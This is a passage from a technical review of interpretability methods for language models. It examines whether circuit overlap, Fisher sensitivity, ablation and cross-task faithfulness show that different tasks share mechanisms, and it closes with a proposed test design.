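At the end of training, ranking the components by local learning coefficient (an estimate of how tightly the task constrains a component's weights) gave a similar order to ranking them by ablation effect, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. Ji and colleagues also tracked each component's Fisher trace across 154 training checkpoints. The median correlation between changes in a component's trace and changes in the damage from ablating it was 0.51. But it was still 0.50 when they paired each trace with the median ablation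 effect of all the components, so most of the agreement comes from a trend common to the whole model.

The Fisher information about a component's gain correlated far more strongly with the ablation effect, at 0.97 or above. The gain is the parameter g when the component's output is multiplied by 1 + g. After Ji and colleagues accounted for this quantity, the trace over the weights had almost no association left with ablation. That makes sense, because setting g to −1 ablates the component. In the one-neuron network, the gain has a Fisher value of 4 on both tasks, and ½g²F gives the exact KL divergence for removing the neuron, which is 2.

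The eight heads in the model's first layer do overlapping work, and this redundancy caused the expected problem. The sum of their Fisher traces tracked the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71) but not the effect of removing all eight together (0.03). These figures come from one model and one artificial task, but they suggest that sensitivity to a component's weights is only a rough guide to whether a task needs the component. An overlap score that combines the sensitivities from two tasks will be rougher still.

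### Shared parts with different jobs

Most studies compare circuits by the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of parts the circuits share divided by the number of parts that appear in either. In the one-neuron network y = v · relu(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂), both tasks use the same neuron as their circuit, so the Jaccard index is 1, even though the neuron responds to f₁ on task A and to f₂ on task B.

Counting connections is an improvement. Task A's circuit runs from f₁ through the neuron to the output, and task B's runs from f₂ through the same neuron to the output. The circuits share one of three connections, a Jaccard index of 0.33. An even better test is to run task B with only task A's circuit intact. The connection from f₂ then carries its corrupted value of 0, so the output and the faithfulness are both 0. Task A's circuit is therefore useless for task B, which the overlap of 0.33 doesn't make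 clear.

### The case for reuse

The best-known evidence that language models reuse circuits comes from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023). Merullo et al. studied GPT-2 Medium on IOI and on Colored Objects, a task that lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. They traced both circuits by path patching and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both.

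They also worked out what the heads do. On IOI, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, *inhibition heads* pass on a signal to ignore it, and *mover heads* copy the remaining name into the answer. On Colored Objects, mostly the same heads detect the repeated object and mostly the same mover heads copy a colour. Between these two steps, three *content gatherer heads* carry information about which object the question refers to. Blocking the content gatherers' attention to the question cut accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, roughly what guessing among three colours would give. Blocking the same attention in randomly chosen heads had no effect.

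The inhibition heads show that a head can be active on a task without helping the model perform it. On Colored Objects, as on IOI, these heads were active. They attended to the colour words but spread their signal over right and wrong colours alike, and replacing their activations slightly improved the model's performance. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that this part of the network behaved as it does on IOI, accuracy on Colored Objects rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit.

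That repair is much better evidence of a shared role than the 78% figure, because it shows the mover heads responding to the same kind of signal on both tasks. But the repair changed the network, so the result is better evidence of what these heads can do on Colored Objects than of what they normally do there.

### Overlap between unrelated tasks

Li and Subramani object that studies of this kind do not distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. For each example, they selected the 10% of components with the highest EAP-IG scores, and they defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of its examples. Circuits for different tasks had a mean Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with about 0.05 for two random sets that each contain 10% of a network's components.

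They then removed each task's circuit and, separately, the circuits of the other five tasks, and compared how much accuracy fell. They repeated this for individual MLP neurons and with a second scoring method, relevance patching, which uses a modified gradient.

| Parts in the circuit | Scoring method | Extra accuracy lost when the removed circuit is the task's own (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 |
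| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 26.8 |

With EAP-IG, removing another task's components damaged performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. Neuron circuits were far more specific but far less stable. A task's component circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the circuit for any one example, compared with only 3.9% for neuron circuits. A neuron circuit can therefore separate two tasks without describing much of what happens on a typical input.

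The scoring method affected circuit overlap more than the task did. Circuits that the two methods found for the *same* task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, less than half the figure for different tasks under EAP-IG alone. This may be partly because EAP-IG favours MLP blocks, which made up over 93% of its circuits in the two Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and a circuit with a tenth of the components contains 23. Two tasks that each picked 23 of the 26 blocks at random would have a Jaccard index of about 0.8. High circuit overlap is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism unless unrelated tasks score lower, and the same applies to overlap in the dominant directions of the Fisher matrix, which nearly all tasks share.

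Li and Subramani allow that the reuse may be real. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three heads) belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. One head mostly attended to the start of the text, and the other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task. If training favours general operations of this sort, the shared core is worth studying and isn't a flaw in the method. Their ablations can't show whether a shared component does the same job in every task, because removing it would harm all six tasks either way. The gap of 0.7 points therefore undermines the inference from overlap to a shared mechanism, but it doesn't show that the tasks have no shared mechanism.

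This weakens the GPT-2 result less than it might seem, because Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, so the MLP blocks that make up most of Li and Subramani's shared core cannot explain the 78% overlap. But the GPT-2 study lacks a proper baseline. Merullo and colleagues mention that a circuit for comparing years shares essentially nothing with the IOI circuit, but that comparison comes from a smaller model, GPT-2 Small.

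Counting shared heads also gives a barely useful head the same weight as an essential one. *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) found that grammar and arithmetic in Gemma-9B shared many heads that contributed weakly, while arithmetic and word problems shared more of the heads that were consistently critical. The first pair could have the higher count even though the second shares more critical heads.

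*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more suitable baseline than randomly chosen parts. The researchers compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task to test whether tasks from one domain, such as language or social reasoning, shared more of them than tasks from different domains. They shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times to see how large a difference chance would produce. Tasks within a domain did share more neurons, so the overlap isn't the same for every pair of tasks, but this result doesn't show what the shared neurons do.

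### Running one task on another's circuit

Hanna and colleagues compared overlap with *cross-task faithfulness*, the performance of one task's circuit on another task. They used five models and ten main tasks. Half were formal, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and half were functional, such as recalling a capital city. For each task, they took the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance.

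Measured by connections, the circuits had a median Jaccard index of 0.11, well above what random connections would give. The overlap varied little with the kind of task. It was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Every circuit contained every MLP block. Removing the connections common to all tasks shrank the circuits by half or more but lowered the median overlap only to 0.10.

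Cross-task faithfulness did separate formal from functional tasks. Its median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 for pairs with one task of each kind. These values are all low, and larger circuits tended to do better on other tasks because they contained more. But when the researchers clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks grouped together, which they had not done when clustered by overlap. The separation was clearer for circuits made of whole components or neurons. Hanna and colleagues prefer cross-task faithfulness because leaving out an important connection lowers the score more than leaving out a trivial one.

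*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) also treats the two measures separately, on the grounds that one task's circuit may support another task even when the two circuits share few connections.

Even high faithfulness on two tasks does not imply one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by looking for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B for a mixture of addition and entity binding. In the entity binding task, the model reads what each of several boxes contains and must recall the contents of one.

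| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's own circuit could do the other task, but the circuit from the mixture did both. Only 28% of the mixture circuit's connections appeared in both of the separate circuits, while 15% appeared only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. The search had combined two mechanisms into one circuit, and the faithfulness score did not show this.

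Rai and colleagues then asked whether a task always has a single mechanism. They wrote variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, such as IOI with three people instead of two. For 136 pairs of variants, they tested whether each variant's circuit worked on the other, and counted a failure only when sampling noise could not explain the shortfall.

| Transfer between the two variants | Pairs | Median Jaccard index |
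|---|---|---|
| In both directions | 43 | 0.54 |
| In one direction only | 86 | 0.55 |
| In neither direction | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap was nearly the same whether circuits transferred both ways or only one way, and somewhat lower for the seven pairs with no transfer. Within one family of variants, overlap followed transfer closely. As the position of the queried box moved from first to eighth in Qwen2.5-7B, overlap with the first position's circuit fell steadily to 0.41, and that circuit's faithfulness fell from 0.93 to 0.27. Across all the pairs, though, a Jaccard index of 0.55 was not enough to predict whether a circuit would work on the other variant.

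One-way transfer is hard to interpret because, as Rai and colleagues point out, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may be distinct and partly overlap. Transfer in both directions shows that the same connections are sufficient for both variants, but given the mixture experiment, it does not rule out two mechanisms inside each circuit. A clear failure to transfer is more informative if the circuit works well on its own task and is not just too small.

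### The same fact in different formats

Two tasks can also use different mechanisms even when they seem to need the same one. For example, we might expect a model to use the same stored fact, that Paris is the capital of France, for an open question, a multiple-choice question and a true-or-false statement. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, looked for parts of the network that store a fact for one format only.

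For each fact and format, they trained a mask that selects a small set of heads and MLP neurons. Training rewarded a mask if removing the selected components stopped the model from giving the answer in that format, and if restoring them recovered the answer after the researchers had replaced the subject (such as "France") with "xx". It penalized a mask for disrupting answers about the same fact in other formats or about other facts in the same format.

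Such sets existed across the models and kinds of fact they examined. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing a set lowered accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, but by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats or on other facts in the same format. Evidence from training fits this. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, a model that already knew a fact in one format and was competent at a second format still could not retrieve the fact in the second.

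The training penalized any mask that included parts used by several formats, so the search would have missed a common store if one existed alongside the separate parts. Finding a separate set for each format therefore shows that some necessary parts are not shared, but not that the formats share nothing. Elhelo and colleagues also say that they do not know how many sets of parts encode each fact.

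Their experiments on step-by-step reasoning suggest that a set can matter for formats other than its own. For landmarks and their countries in Gemma-2-9B, removing the parts for one format reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly and by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing the most damaging set from another format reduced accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11% to 31% for reasoned answers. The parts the model needs for the same question in the same format can therefore depend on whether it reasons first. An overlap score computed from direct answers would be a poor guide to the parts the model uses when it reasons.

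### The same heads in different roles

Ablation shows that a task needs a part, and transfer shows that a set of connections is enough, but neither shows what the part contributes. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* describes an attention head in Llama-3.1-8B that writes a signal close to the word "cities" when the task is to name a country's capital, and one close to "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. The researchers also copied the outputs of a task's heads into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Outputs recorded from either instructions or worked examples for the same task made the model more likely to perform it. Outputs from a related task, naming the currency, did not have the same effect, although the two tasks share some heads.

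Mohapatra and Bassett tested for changes of role more directly by keeping the information in the prompt fixed and changing only the question. Each prompt states whether each of the arrows A→B, B→C and A→C is present in a small graph. One task asks whether A→B and B→C are both present, forming a path, and the other asks whether A→C is present.

They measured three attention heads and one later point in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every component adds its output. For each task they recorded two sets of numbers:

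- **Importance** is how much the model's preference for the correct answer falls when a site's activation is replaced by its average. Four sites give four values.
- **Influence** is how much a later site moves when the researchers push an earlier head's output a fixed distance. Four sites in order give six pairs.

Each set forms a *profile*, and the angle between the profiles for the two tasks measures how much the pattern changes, regardless of its overall size. In Gemma-2-9B, the influence profile rotated by 30.17° more than the importance profile, which rotated by about 4°. The difference was 11.98° in Qwen3-14B, 14.22° in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.83° in Falcon-H1-7B.

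The 30.17° figure is weak evidence that the same sites matter about as much as before while their effects on one another change. The residual-stream site supplies at least 97.8% of the importance profile's squared length, so the profile could hardly rotate whatever the heads did. That site's own effect in Gemma fell from 8.04 to 3.31 logits between the tasks, but an angle doesn't measure changes in size. With the three heads alone, the influence profile in Gemma rotated by 0.48° and the importance profile by 1.17°. Influence rotated more than importance in two of the four models and less in the other two, and none of the differences was statistically reliable.

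In a second, much more convincing experiment, each prompt asked whether one of two facts was present, either Fact 1 (A→B) or Fact 2 (B→C). Mohapatra and Bassett averaged the difference between the model's early activations under the two questions, then added it to the activations while the written question still asked about Fact 1. Gemma and Qwen switched to the answer for Fact 2 on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, and kept the right answer on all 512 where the two answers matched. Random changes of the same size never altered an answer.

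The table shows how strongly one late head in Gemma responded to each fact, measured as the average squared change in the head's output when the fact went from absent to present.

| Fact that changed | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | 16.42 | 0.14 |
| Fact 2 | 0.21 | 16.67 |
| Fact 3 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Total | 16.75 | 16.95 |

The head went from responding almost entirely to Fact 1 to responding almost entirely to Fact 2, while its total response changed by about 1%. Most heads in the later layers of both models shifted in the same direction, and their effects on later parts shifted too. The edit reduced the squared distance between the influence profile and the normal profile for the Fact 2 question by 93.2% in Gemma and 76.7% in Qwen.

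A sensitivity score could miss both kinds of change. If a head responds just as strongly to a different fact, and the answer depends just as much on its output, the Fisher entries for the weights that carry that output needn't change, as with the weight v in the one-neuron network. For a change of influence, suppose a head's output h reaches the answer through part P on task A and through part Q on task B, each with a slope of 1. The total slope is then 1 on both tasks, so the Fisher entries for the head's own weights match, and so does the damage from ablating it. But the influence profile rotates by 90°, from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A full Fisher matrix could show this difference because it would include the weights of P and Q, but a score for the head alone could not.

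The experiment supports only limited conclusions about mechanisms because its heads contribute little to the answer on their own. Restoring either of the two later heads to its behaviour before the edit undid less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer, so most of that effect must come through other parts of the network or through many heads at once.

Whether the head changes its role also depends on the level of description. It reports a different fact on each task, but at a higher level its job on both is to report whichever fact the question asks about. If a single algorithm, "look up fact k", handles both tasks, swapping an internal pointer from "Fact 1" to "Fact 2" should produce the new answer every time, and it does. The experiment that shows a change of role is therefore also good evidence for a shared algorithm, so researchers have to state which level they mean before testing.

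### A test for one pair of tasks

Two-step questions like those of Elhelo and colleagues make a good test case. Suppose task A asks for the capital of the country that contains a landmark, and task B asks for that country's official language. For the Kharga Oasis the answers are Cairo and Arabic, and for the Eiffel Tower they are Paris and French. The hypothesis is that the network identifies the country in the same way on both tasks, then looks up a different fact about it.

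One can compare the Fisher overlap of A and B in each layer with the overlap of A and each of 19 unrelated tasks, such as giving the past tense of a verb. All the tasks should have one-word answers and prompts of similar length, and some of the unrelated tasks should mention landmarks without requiring the country. If B were no different from the unrelated tasks, it would have a 5% chance of having the highest overlap with A in any given layer, so across many layers it should rank first in a few by chance.

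In a cross-task ablation, the researcher uses patching to find the components that matter for identifying the country on task A, then removes them on new prompts from A, B and the unrelated tasks. Replacing activations with values from a corrupted input is safer than setting them to zero, which can push later parts of the model into states that never normally occur. Because components can be redundant, the researcher should remove them in groups as well as one at a time, and then repeat the whole procedure starting from task B.

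To exchange intermediate activations between tasks, an experimenter can run task A on the Kharga Oasis, record the activations thought to represent Egypt, and copy them into a run of task B on the Eiffel Tower. As a control, the experimenter can copy activations from a question about another French landmark, which should leave the answer as "French".

The role check has two steps for each component that passed the earlier tests. The first is to change the country while keeping the question fixed, and see whether the component responds in the same way on both tasks. The second is to shift the component's output by the same amount on each task and measure how every later part of the model responds.

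| Test | Outcome | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | B is no closer to A than the unrelated tasks are | No evidence of special sharing, though the network could run the same algorithm on separate weights |
| | B is closer than all of them | Unusual shared sensitivity, which justifies the other tests |
| Ablation | Only A suffers | Separate components, or a backup on task B |
| | A, B and the unrelated tasks suffer | General-purpose parts |
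| | A and B suffer, the others don't | Components that this pair in particular needs |
| Exchange | "French" | The activations don't carry the country in a form B can use, or B has another copy |
| | "Cairo" | The activations carry the question or the answer along with the country |
| | "Arabic" | Both tasks can use the same representation of the country |
| Role check | Same responses, same effects on later parts | A shared role |
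| | Same responses, different effects | The component detects the same thing, but the tasks use it differently |
| | Different responses | A shared component with a different role on each task |

If the exchange gives "Arabic" but the ablations affect only one task at a time, separate parts probably write the country in a common format. If the overlap is high and the ablations harm both tasks but the exchange fails in every layer, the shared parts probably do something other than identify the country. Success on all four tests would support a shared mechanism for identifying the country, but the network could still look up the capital and the language in completely different ways.
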